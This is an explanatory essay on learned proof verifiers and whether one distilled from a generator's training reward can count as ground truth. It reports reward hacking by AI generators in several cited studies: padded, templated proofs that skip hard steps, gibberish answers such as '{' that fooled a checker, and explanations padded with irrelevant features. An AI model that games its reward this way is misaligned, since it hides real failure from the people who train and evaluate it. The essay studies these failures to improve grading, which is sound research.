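# Can a learned verifier that shares a generator's training reward serve as ground truth?

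## What is a learned verifier, and what would make it ground truth?

A learned verifier is a trained model that reads a piece of work and judges whether it is correct. The work here is mostly mathematical proofs in ordinary language, the kind contestants write at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition of six problems worth seven points each. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Official graders marked the six proofs it submitted. But the system had written 384 attempts at each problem in its first round alone, and training had used far more. No team of mathematicians could have read them all, so other models read them instead.

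The value of such a verdict depends very much on what the verifier learned from. In some recent systems, it learned from the same scores that had been used to train the proof-writing model.

That proof-writing model is the generator. Suppose its task is to find every positive integer n that divides 2ⁿ − 1, and it writes this:

> n = 1 works. If n is a prime p, Fermat's little theorem says that p divides 2ᵖ − 2, so p cannot divide the next integer, 2ᵖ − 1. Any other n > 1 has a prime factor, so the same argument applies. Hence n = 1 is the only solution.

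The answer is right, but the sentence about "any other n" does not prove it. For example, n = 21 has the prime factor 7, which does divide 2²¹ − 1, because 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1 on division by 7. A short, sound proof, which the generator did not give, takes p to be the smallest prime factor of n and d the smallest positive exponent for which p divides 2ᵈ − 1. Then d divides both n and p − 1, and since n has no divisor strictly between 1 and p, d must be 1, which would make p divide 1.

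Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which the generator writes several attempts at a problem, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights (the numerical settings that determine its output) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is the training reward. In NVIDIA's run, each batch had 128 problems with 16 attempts each, or 2,048 proofs to grade. The algorithm receives information about the mathematics only through the score, so if the grader gives full marks to a proof that says "the same argument applies", the generator becomes a little more likely to write that sentence again.

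### Why a proof needs a reader

A grader that looked only at the final answer would pass the solution above. Checking an answer is nearly mechanical, since a program can compare "n = 1" with a stored value. Much of the recent progress in machine mathematics came from rewards based on such checks, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Kyars's *What is RLVR?* describes it as learning from checkable outcomes, executable feedback or formal validation. A textbook chapter published by Manning explains that a verification function, such as answer matching or a unit test, replaces the learned reward model used in older practice.

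Even answer checking is now sometimes done by a model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, an evaluation platform that used a symbolic parser to compare answers until August 2026, by which time harder problems had made the parser brittle. A language model now compares them, and on earlier questions it agrees with the known label for 99.65% of responses. However, the model is given the reference answer and only has to decide whether two expressions are equal.

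Proofs offer no such shortcut, because two correct proofs of one theorem may not share a sentence, and a wrong proof may differ from a right one by a single unjustified step. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists common faults in models' proofs, such as assuming the conclusion, testing small cases instead of giving a general argument, adding assumptions to the problem, and citing plausible theorems that do not exist. A proof with any of these faults can still reach the right answer, so a verifier has to check the argument itself. Formal proof checkers such as Lean do this mechanically, but only for proofs written in a special programming language.

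Only mathematicians or models can grade proofs written in ordinary prose, and training needs too many grades too quickly for mathematicians to supply them. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small proof-writing model in *QED-Nano* and chose the smaller of two candidate graders because it judged nearly as well and answered sooner. Training on prose proofs therefore brings back the learned grader that answer matching had replaced.

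### Errors, rubrics and ground truth

A verifier can make a false accept, by passing a wrong proof, or a false reject, by failing a correct one. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either error when correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all of which contained critical errors. It correctly rejected 41, for an accuracy of 85%, but all seven proofs it accepted were wrong. Neither including a reference solution in the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five judgments fixed this.

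Most verifiers apply a rubric, a set of written grading criteria. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric that gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a generally correct one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with fatal errors or severe omissions. NVIDIA's search used the same scale. Qu and colleagues instead had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a separate seven-point rubric for each training problem, with points for intermediate results, a list of claims that earn nothing, and deductions. One of these rubrics gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded, and 2 for showing that it is periodic.

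A rubric still leaves room for judgment. The missing case in the proof above looks like a severe omission, since all the difficulty is in the composite numbers. But a reader who knows the smallest-prime-factor trick may fill in the missing case without noticing and give the proof 0.5, or even 1.

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the output of another. Qu and colleagues began by distilling their generator from the larger DeepSeekMath-V2, using 7,500 of its proofs. A distilled verifier is trained to reproduce another grader's verdicts instead of proofs.

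Strictly, ground truth is whether the proof is correct. Researchers also use the term for labels they trust to report this, sometimes too readily. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human labels in one large collection of graded proofs are about 90% accurate, and they consider its test set too noisy for evaluating strong verifiers. When Moshkov and colleagues audited NVIDIA's verifiers, they used the scores of a jury of three models from other companies as ground truth. The jury and the system's own verifier both gave the IMO submission about 32 points, but the official total was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded each proof one point.

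Treating a verifier as ground truth means taking its verdict as final, so that nobody checks further once it accepts an answer, and any conflicting evidence is assumed to be wrong. A verifier must meet a much higher standard to be ground truth than to be useful. One that errs fairly often can still help a great deal, depending on the task.

### Four jobs for a verifier

One job of a learned verifier is to supply the training reward. For this it must be fast, and its scores must separate better from worse attempts at the same problem, because the algorithm can't learn which attempts to favor from identical scores. Most importantly, it must make few false accepts, since training makes whatever earns reward more common. False rejects waste effort but do less damage. *MaxProof*, the AI company MiniMax's account of its proof system, therefore gives reducing false accepts priority over average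 accuracy.

A verifier can also determine when a search stops. After training, a system working on a hard problem may write hundreds of candidates, score them, revise the promising ones and repeat. NVIDIA's search ran for up to eight rounds and accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments of it gave full marks. Moshkov and colleagues explain that the rule is this strict because a false accept does more harm than a false reject. A false accept ends the search on an invalid proof, and no later stage writes new ones. After a false reject, the proof stays in the pool, usually near the top, and the search takes longer. On their audit set, by the jury's labels, the rule passed about 1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81% of the correct ones, which makes it far too strict for grading proofs but sensible for stopping a search. DeepSeekMath-V2 requires a proof to pass 64 checks, and MaxProof continues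 until it has two candidates with perfect scores, in case one is a false accept.

Choosing among candidates needs only a ranking. A verifier that overrates every proof by the same amount still picks the best one, so its absolute scores matter far less than its ability to distinguish proofs of similar quality. For this step, NVIDIA used a different prompt, with scores from 0 to 7, and averaged 48 judgments per finalist. Other systems compare proofs in pairs and run a tournament. The top-ranked proof can still be wrong. In one set that Mahdavi and colleagues used to test selection, 15 of the 29 problems had no correct proof among their 16 candidates, so even a perfect selector would have returned a wrong proof for those problems.

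Ground truth matters most when reporting results, because the verdict becomes a public claim about how good the generator is. Both kinds of error distort the reported figure. Reusing the verifier from the search also distorts it, because the search has already selected proofs that this verifier scores highly. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, separates the final judging from the search. Three separately sampled GPT-5.5 judges receive only the original problem and the final proof, and two must pass it, regardless of what the verifier inside the search decided. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses its own verifier to score some results and human experts to score others.

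Qu and colleagues trained against one model and reported scores from another, Gemini 3 Pro, though Gemini had also written the training rubrics. An experienced human evaluator checked a sample of the proofs. The evaluator agreed with Gemini's scores on most problems, occasionally found them slightly high, and rejected one computation-heavy solution outright.

A developer can give several of these jobs to one model. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as generator, verifier, refiner and ranker. Good performance as a ranker is weak grounds for trusting that model's scores in a results table.

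### How a verifier can depend on the generator's reward

A verifier and the reward that trained the generator can have a common origin in at least four ways.

1. The verifier trains on the reward's verdicts. MaxProof's verifier learned from the final judgments that had scored its generator, which makes it a distilled verifier in the full sense.
2. The verifier applies the same rubric as the reward. In DeepSeekMath-V2 the generator has that rubric too, as part of its instructions.
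3. The verifier and the generator start from the same weights. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator begins as a copy of its verifier, and NVIDIA's three checkpoints (saved versions of a model) all descend from one.
4. The same stronger model teaches both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the example proofs and also the example judgments from which one of NVIDIA's checkpoints learned to do both tasks.

These ties often occur together, and some are closer than others. A verifier trained on the reward's verdicts learns to reproduce its decisions, including its mistakes. A verifier that shares the reward's rubric takes on the same definition of a good proof, including its omissions. Two models that share weights or a teacher may have the same gaps in mathematical knowledge, even if neither had access to the other's verdicts.

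There is some evidence that such relationships between models affect judging. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish three relationships between a judge and the model that wrote a generator's training data: they are the same model, one descends from the other (by further training or by learning from its output), or they belong to the same product family. In the main experiment, the researchers trained small models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or LLaMA 3.3, then had the three large models judge the results. For each pair of judges, they measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student, the small model trained on its answers, exceeded the pair's average win rate for that student. With Mistral-7B as the student, the excess averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. So a relationship can produce a large bias or no visible one.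 The questions were open-ended chat requests, and the bias was strongest where the judgment was subjective, so the numbers may not apply to proofs.

### The question

Suppose the training reward would accept a proof, and a verifier with one or more of these ties to the reward also accepts it. Does the verifier's verdict add any evidence that the proof is correct, beyond the reward's acceptance?

Write C for "the proof is correct", R for "the reward accepts it" and V for "the verifier accepts it". The question is whether P(C | R, V), the probability of correctness given both acceptances, is higher than P(C | R). Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, gives:

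P(C | R, V) / P(not C | R, V) = [P(C | R) / P(not C | R)] × [P(V | C, R) / P(V | not C, R)]

The verifier affects the result only through the last bracket of the formula. Suppose 80 of every 100 proofs that the reward accepts are correct. A verifier that passes 90% of the correct proofs and 90% of the wrong ones leaves 72 correct and 18 wrong, so the share of correct proofs is still 80%. If it passes only 30% of the wrong ones, 72 correct and 6 wrong remain, and the share rises to 92%. The formula doesn't include the verifier's accuracy over proofs in general. For a given pass rate on correct proofs, the verifier's effect depends only on how often it passes wrong proofs that the reward has already accepted.

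## What happens when a generator is trained against a fallible grader?

Training pushes a generator toward whatever the grader accepts, so the wrong proofs that the grader accepts are not a random sample of wrong proofs. A grader that makes few mistakes on an untrained model's proofs may therefore make many more on the proofs of a model trained on its scores.

The arithmetic of a single update shows how this happens. The algorithm that MiniMax uses compares attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its weight in the update is

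Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Suppose the generator makes 16 attempts at a problem that is too hard for it. All 16 are wrong, but the grader mistakenly gives one of them full marks and the rest zero. Then μ is 1/16, σ is about 0.24, the false accept gets a weight of +3.9, and each of the others gets −0.26. Everything the generator learns from this problem comes from the grader's mistake. If one attempt is correct and the grader rejects it along with the others, all the rewards are equal and the problem teaches nothing. So false accepts do the most harm on the hardest problems, where there are few correct proofs to compete with them.

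### MiniMax's M2 run

Chen and colleagues describe a long training run that failed in this way. The run was part of MiniMax's M2 series, the predecessor of the M3 model behind MaxProof, and used a single judge to score each proof against a rubric. The training metrics looked good for several hundred iterations, but a closer look at the proofs then revealed four recurring faults.

The proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, and the hidden reasoning before them grew even faster. A long proof is more likely to contain the phrases a rubric mentions, and gaps in it are harder to find. The proofs also converged on one layout, with numbered "Step" headings, a "Verification" section and a final-answer block. By the end, 70–80% of them had this layout, including proofs of problems it didn't suit. The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%, while openings such as "To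 prove" fell from about 80% to 10%.

The third habit damaged the mathematics more directly. The generator wrote "it can be shown" or "after simplification" in place of the hard part of the argument. The judge rarely caught this, because the surrounding steps were correct and the rubric's keywords were present. In the fourth, the generator drifted toward whatever this particular judge scored highly, including kinds of error it graded leniently. Chen and colleagues consider this the most harmful of the four, since it can raise the score a lot while the proofs stay the same or get worse.

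MiniMax used a separate scorer to check how far the training judge's scores had drifted from correctness. Chen and colleagues counted a false accept when the judge gave a proof at least 0.7 out of 1 and the separate scorer gave it 0.3 or less. False accepts rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% of all proofs during training, but some of the rise could come from the judge giving more high scores overall, even if each high score was as reliable as before. The definition also leaves out proofs with middling scores, such as one that got 1.0 from the judge and 0.4 from the separate scorer.

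The researchers also built a dashboard of nine signals meant to reveal this kind of drift early. Three concern scores: the gap between training and evaluation scores, a score distribution that splits into two peaks, and differences in score between proof problems and other problems. Three more track the text's length (visible and hidden), layout and opening words. One counts phrases that assert something without proof, and another counts how often the model corrects itself with "Wait" in its hidden reasoning. The ninth combines the evidence into an overall hacking score.

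These signals are easy to compute because nobody has to know whether a proof is correct. For the same reason, they can't establish that anything is wrong. A generator that is improving may also write longer proofs and settle on a layout. A gap between training and evaluation scores is little evidence about the judge if the same judge produced both, as it did for MiniMax's private evaluation set, because a habit that earns undeserved credit on the training problems will probably earn it on new ones.

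### Thirty proofs with perfect scores

For a more direct check, MiniMax took 30 proofs with perfect scores from the training judge, all from steps 200 to 250 of the run, when the training metrics still looked healthy. An "independent expert judge" graded them again with the same problems, reference solutions and rubrics. Chen and colleagues report that it found 5 proofs correct, 15 partly correct and 10 wrong. Its average score was 0.55, against 0.99 from the training judge.

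Thirty proofs is a small sample. Even if MiniMax drew them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are correct runs from about 7% to 34%. The audit also covers only one stretch of the run, so it can't show how much less reliable a perfect score had become since the start.

Still, a result like this would leave many flawed proofs for a second verifier to filter out. If 5 of every 30 proofs with perfect scores are correct, the odds of correctness are 1 to 5. By the formula in the previous section, a verifier must pass correct proofs 20 times as often as flawed ones to raise the share of correct proofs to 80%. If it passes 90% of the correct ones, it can pass only 4.5% of the flawed ones. A faithful copy of the training judge would leave the odds at about 1 to 5.

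In one published example, the problem is to determine whether marble tiles, each made of four unit squares in a certain shape, can be laid on a rectangular floor so that every square of the floor is under the same number of tiles. The floor is first 2004 × 2006 and then 2005 × 2006. A figure showed the tile's shape, but the text given to the generator did not include it.

The generator's proof notes this, then tries to infer the shape from the wording of the question. It rules out a straight tile because both floors would then be possible, and a two-part question presumably has two different answers. A 2 × 2 tile works only when both sides of the floor are even, which gives "yes" for one floor and "no" for the other, so the proof adopts that tile and works through it in tidy numbered steps. It dismisses the remaining shapes as "checked via dual-colorings and system analysis" but includes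 no such analysis. The training judge gave the proof 1.0, and the second judge gave it 0.1.

Chen and colleagues present this as format hacking, in which a polished layout earned the marks. They may be right, but the judge may instead have matched the two final answers to the reference solution and checked nothing else. Regrading the same text without its headings would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the problem should not have been in the training set. Nobody could have proved the answer without the figure, so any high score on it rewarded a guess.

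### Who was the expert judge?

A podcast about the paper, *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), describes the second judge as a human expert. The paper's wording suggests it was a language model, because Chen and colleagues write that they "prompted" the judge and condensed its "structured response", but they never name a person or a model.

The judge made mathematical mistakes. One of the four published cases uses a problem from the 2010 IMO. Six boxes start with one coin each, two kinds of move shift and multiply the coins, and the contestant must decide whether the last box can end up with exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins while the others are empty. The generator answered yes, but its proof relied on assertions it never proved. The judge scored the proof 0.05 and said the correct answer was no, because a certain weighted sum of the coins never changes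 modulo 2011. The judge's argument relies on 2⁵ leaving the same remainder as −1 when divided by 2011, but 2⁵ leaves 32 and −1 leaves 2010.

The correct answer is yes. Zantema, who proposed the problem, gives a full solution in *A problem from IMO 2010* (2011). His construction first gets seven coins into the third box with all the others empty. It then turns them into a tower of seven 2s in the fourth box, discards the surplus, and doubles what remains into the last box. Chen and colleagues repeat the judge's wrong answer in their commentary. The judge's prompt included a reference solution, so either the judge did not follow it or that solution was also wrong.

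In another case, the problem was to find the positive integers that can't be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with integers x and y greater than 1. The generator's list consisted of 4 and every odd square from 9 upward. The judge gave 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) as a counterexample, but that fraction is 24/3 = 8, and 9 does belong on the list. The list is still wrong because it includes 15² = 225, which equals (26² − 1)/(2² − 1).

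In both cases the generator's proof was unsound and deserved far less than full marks, so the judge's low scores were roughly right even though its reasons were wrong. The audit is good evidence that the training judge was far too generous. The 17% figure is weaker evidence, because it depends on where a visibly fallible judge drew the line between correct and partly correct.

### A fine-tuned answer checker

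The M2 run has no control run with the same generator and a different grader. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a simpler task in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained the same generator, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same mathematics problems with the same algorithm, and changed only the grader between runs. The problems had short known answers, so the grader only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference.

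The simplest grader was a program with handwritten rules for comparing expressions. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference has π/4. On the hardest dataset, one of them rejected 22% of the correct answers. In other runs, a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. One setup used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B unmodified, and another used a fine-tuned version called R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B.

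To produce the fine-tuning data, a larger model answered 1,000 problems eight times each, and GPT-4o marked whether each answer matched the reference. The small model then judged the answers too, and the researchers trained it on the roughly 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. This made it a verifier distilled from GPT-4o. By the usual measures, the fine-tuning worked. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the small model recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of those it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

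During the generator's training, Huang and colleagues regularly had GPT-4o grade a sample of 1,000 problems and compared the result with the reward. For about 450 iterations the two agreed under every grader. Then the reward from the fine-tuned checker shot up while GPT-4o's score fell steeply. The generator had discovered that the checker would accept a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, as a correct answer. The rules alone and the version with the untrained model stayed close to GPT-4o throughout. (One sentence of the paper lists R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B among the stable graders, but this must be a slip, since the rest of the section and its examples of hacked answers identify it as the one that failed.)

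The collapse barely shows in the benchmark averages for each run's best checkpoint, which were 55.6 with the fine-tuned checker, 55.0 with rules alone and 57.3 with the untrained model. It is clearer on a second mathematics dataset, where the run with the fine-tuned checker reached 55.5, against 58.7 for the rules. When the researchers trained on general science questions, the reward and GPT-4o's score diverged after about 200 iterations. The generator ended at 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, down from 36.4% before training, whereas training with the rules raised it to 41.4%.

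The fine-tuned checker had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, and it failed when measured against GPT-4o. Its training examples were ordinary answers from a competent model, so they did little to teach it how to judge a lone bracket. The generator, trained on the checker's scores, ended up producing the kind of input that those examples had left out.

A checker that isn't exploited in one training run may still be vulnerable. Huang and colleagues tested the checkers on 471 problems with 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer. Empty symbols such as "{" fooled the fine-tuned checker 29.5% of the time, but they also fooled the untrained model 23.6% of the time, even though no generator had exploited this in training. The researchers suspect that their generators weren't strong enough to find the weakness. xVerify-3B-Ia, a different fine-tuned checker that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning,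 was hardly ever fooled, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score through a full training run. Huang and colleagues recommend checkers of this type. But xVerify-3B-Ia also had different training data and twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned checker that failed, so the comparison doesn't establish that leaving out the reasoning made it harder to fool.

GPT-4o was a reasonable reference for this task because it agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the task was much easier than grading proofs, and the exploits were correspondingly crude, whereas the M2 generator's false accepts looked like mathematics.

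### Measuring against an exact standard

MiniMax and Huang and colleagues both had to use another grader as ground truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task for which a program can compute the correct score. In this task, a software access policy allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The generator has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check them all.

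A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no feature can be dropped from it. An explanation's precision is the share of its cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and its recall is the largest share of any one such reason that it covers. The true reward combines the two,

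F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length or a misstated decision. Suppose three features settle a decision and an explanation cites those three along with five irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8, and F₁ is about 0.55. A grader that asks only whether the cited features are sufficient would give it full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of flawed grader and trained a four-billion-parameter generator against each for 150 steps, while the exact program scored every explanation in parallel. Before training, they also measured each grader's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations that differ in true quality, with ties counted as half. The generator started with a true score of 0.731 on policies held out from training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from runs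 with different random seeds.

| Grader | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Gives no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
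| Noise, 15% | Same | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Same | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Reads the explanation in place of a program | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency grader reproduced the M2 problem on a smaller scale. In the first run, its score ended at 0.940 while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The generator had learned to cite nearly everything, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations used fewer words, so an alarm based on length, like one of MiniMax's nine signals, would have missed the problem.

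Random noise at 15% did about as much harm as the sufficiency grader, leaving the generator 0.21 below the average of the exact runs, compared with 0.22. But the noisy grader's scores were lower than the true ones, so a developer would not have mistaken that run for a success. The outcome-only grader soon gave every explanation full marks for naming the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward for the generator to learn from.

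Across the runs, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple relation:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here damage is the true score lost relative to exact training, s is the selection error, and u is the fraction of steps on which the rewards differed. The constant β was 1.81 for graders that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them. The same amount of misranking therefore did more than twice as much damage when the grader overrated explanations. This supports MiniMax's focus on false accepts, but other evidence is mixed. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false rejects did more harm than random false accepts on grade-school arithmetic.

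The formula is a rough guide at best. For the outcome-only grader, with s at about 0.5 and u at 13/150, it predicts a loss of 0.08, about half the actual 0.16. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, generous graders again caused larger losses for a given amount of misranking, but the constants changed. The sufficiency grader lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, but the losses were between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Several planned tests failed to explain why the losses were smaller.

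The language-model grader's good result also calls for caution, because it came from a single run and the model only had to identify which features an explanation cited. A program that knew the correct reasons did the rest of the grading. A judge of proofs has to find the errors by itself, and the M2 judge failed at this.

The generator's strength at the start of training did change whether the sufficiency grader caused harm. With the second model, Phi-3.5-mini, a generator that started at a true score of 0.672 lost 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. After more preliminary training had raised its starting score to 0.764, with nothing else changed, it lost 0.087. This fits Huang and colleagues' suspicion that their untrained checker held up only because the generator was too weak to exploit it. A grader that holds up in one training run may therefore fail in the next, when the generator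 is better.

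## How is a verifier distilled from the reward that trained the generator?

After the M2 run, MiniMax replaced its single judge with a much stricter grader and trained a new generator on the new scores. It then trained a verifier to reproduce the grader's verdicts, and merged the generator and verifier into one model, M3, which writes a proof under one prompt and judges it under another. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, the model launched on June 1, 2026, with about 428 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights.

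### The grader

DeepSeek had its model grade its own proofs. Chen and colleagues at MiniMax thought their models were not yet good enough at checking, so they used outside frontier models and put every proof through four steps.

Code first catches obvious failures, such as an excessively long solution, and scores them zero without calling a judge. A model then rewrites the remaining proofs in a uniform format, which removes the headings and stock phrases that had earned undeserved marks in the M2 run. Three judge configurations, built from two models, score each rewritten proof from 0 to 1. At least one applies a rubric, and at least one must find errors without a rubric. The lowest of the three scores becomes the training reward.

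With two judges, a generator that learns to score well with one still has to score well with the other. The judge without a rubric makes it harder for the generator to gain marks by mentioning the rubric's keywords. MiniMax took most of its problems from public olympiad material on the web, usually with a reference solution from a forum comment. A model helped write each rubric, following examples from human annotators.

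A model that rewrites a proof to tidy it may also repair it. If it replaces "after simplification" with a worked derivation, the judges will be grading mathematics that the generator never wrote. Chen and colleagues guard against a similar problem later, during the search, by prompting the verifier to separate what a proof contains from what the verifier worked out itself. They count this among the changes that helped most, but give no figures.

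The effect of minimum aggregation depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges passes 10% of wrong proofs and fails 10% of correct ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three pass only 0.1% of the wrong proofs, but at least one fails 27% of the correct ones. If they always err on the same proofs, both rates stay at 10%.

MiniMax also discards all the attempts at a problem if their scores vary too little. Because the scores are continuous, a group of attempts may score nearly the same, and the update described in the previous section magnifies small differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If eight attempts score 0.50 and eight score 0.52, their weights are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. But a difference of 0.02 between two language-model judgments is probably noise. The filter doesn't remove a group with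 one false accept among zeros, because those scores vary a lot.

### Why accuracy comes second

After the M2 run, Chen and colleagues concluded that accuracy on a fixed test set was not enough. For M3, they decided to minimize false accepts, even if that meant more false rejects.

A less accurate grader can be the better one. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 attempted proofs of hard problems are correct. Grader A misjudges 5% of both the correct and the wrong proofs, so it passes 95 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 95%, but about a third of the proofs it rewards are wrong. Grader B passes only 40 correct proofs and 5 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 93.5%, but only one in nine of the proofs it rewards is wrong.

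Grader B gives the generator fewer useful examples, and MiniMax's pipeline did slow training noticeably. Chen and colleagues accepted this to get a reward they could trust. But the few false accepts that remain are flawed proofs in which no configuration could find an error, and training will favor whatever features those proofs share.

### Copying the verdicts

The outside judges take a few seconds to tens of seconds per proof. That is tolerable during training but too slow for a search that may need hundreds of checks on a single problem. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their own model to do the same job, and report that it takes only hundreds of milliseconds.

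The verifier's training data was a by-product of training the generator. For every proof the generator wrote, each judge had produced an analysis, a list of errors and a verdict. MiniMax kept the output of the judge that gave the lowest score, because that score had been the generator's reward. The distilled verifier therefore learned from the same judgments that trained the generator, and from the written reasons for them. MiniMax split the data by problem so that proofs of the same problem could not appear in both the training and test sets.

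The verifier's output has the same three parts:

1. An assessment, which goes through the proof step by step.
2. A list of specific errors, or "none".
3. One of four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, has errors, or fundamentally wrong.

About 65% of the collected examples had the verdict "no errors" or "has errors", so MiniMax rebalanced the four classes to keep the verifier from neglecting the other two.

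Chen and colleagues considered having the verifier predict a score from 0 to 7, but rejected the idea because a model can learn which kinds of text tend to score well without finding any mistakes. They trained it by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

R = 0.7 × R_error + 0.3 × R_verdict

R_error measures how well the verifier's list of errors matches the judge's. Another frontier model scores the match, giving half the credit for identifying the right step and half for describing the right kind of fault. R_verdict is 1 if the verifier's verdict is the same as the judge's, 0.5 if it is a neighboring one, and 0 otherwise. For example, the verifier gets 0.5 for the verdict "has errors" on a proof that the judge says has minor gaps.

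The weighting prevents the verifier from doing well by guessing verdicts. Suppose the four verdicts are equally common and a verifier always answers "minor gaps". It is exactly right on a quarter of the proofs and one step off on half, so its average R_verdict is 0.5. If the verdict were the whole reward, the verifier would earn half the maximum without reading any proofs. Under MiniMax's formula, this strategy earns 0.15, plus whatever its made-up errors earn by matching by chance.

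Chen and colleagues describe the verdict as a function of the error list, so that the two "cannot drift out of sync". The format doesn't guarantee this, since a model can still list a serious error and then write "no errors". The reward discourages such an answer only when it differs from the judge's.

That reward measures agreement with the judge, so it also penalizes a verifier for finding errors the judge missed. If all three configurations missed an error, the target list is "none" and the target verdict is "no errors". A verifier that also misses the error gets the full reward of 1. One that reports it gets no credit for its list and at most 0.15 for its verdict, which it receives only if it calls the error a minor gap.

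### Repairs face the same grader

MiniMax also trained a model to repair proofs, again from by-products of the generator's training. Each example consists of a problem, a flawed proof and the judge's account of the flaws. Starting from the trained generator, the researchers sampled several corrections per example, scored them with the four-step grader, and fine-tuned the generator on those that passed. Chen and colleagues say in the paper that only a verdict of "no errors" counted as a pass, but in MiniMax's blog post they say that they also kept repairs with minor gaps.

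The filter ensures only that the grader accepted the new version, although by their account it ensures that every example is a real repair. A correction that removes the sentence the grader objected to but leaves the gap in place may also pass. The repair model would then learn to hide such gaps, and the distilled verifier might miss them because it learned from the same grader.

### Where the verifier decides

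MaxProof, the search procedure, uses the merged model for every task and never uses the outside judges. It starts with 32 proofs and runs for at most ten rounds. In each round it picks up to four proofs and revises each in two ways. A "patch" fixes only the faults the verifier listed, while a "rewrite" tries a different approach, on the assumption that the faults mean the current one is stuck. Both versions join the pool, which can grow to 32 + 10 × 4 × 2 = 112 proofs. The verifier checks each proof four times, for up to 448 checks per problem.

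| Stage | What happens | What the verifier decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Each proof gets the lowest of its four scores | The score and the list of faults |
| Choosing proofs to revise | The four best go forward, leaving out near-duplicates and proofs with perfect scores | Which are the best, and which need no more work |
| Revision | The model patches and rewrites each one | What the patch has to fix |
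| Stopping | The search ends early if two proofs have perfect scores | Whether they do |
| Final choice | The four highest-scoring proofs meet in a knockout tournament, with three votes per match | Which proofs enter |

Only the tournament's winner is chosen without the verifier's scores, and M3 is still the judge, prompted to pick the more correct of two proofs. Chen and colleagues added the tournament because the best proofs' scores are often too close to separate them. The stopping rule requires two perfect scores because two independently written proofs are less likely to both be wrong. This reasoning holds as long as the two proofs don't share a flaw that the verifier tends to miss.

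It is unclear whether the verifier sees a reference solution during the search. In the published algorithm, it receives only the problem and the proof, but the verifier prompt in the paper's appendix also has a place for a reference solution. Including one is unremarkable during training, but in a contest it would give the verifier the answer, making the search a much weaker test of whether M3 can judge proofs by itself.

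### Results on two olympiads

With a single attempt at each problem, M3 scored 27 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO and 26 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). With MaxProof, it scored 35 and 36, enough for a gold medal in both contests, and got full marks on nine of the twelve problems.

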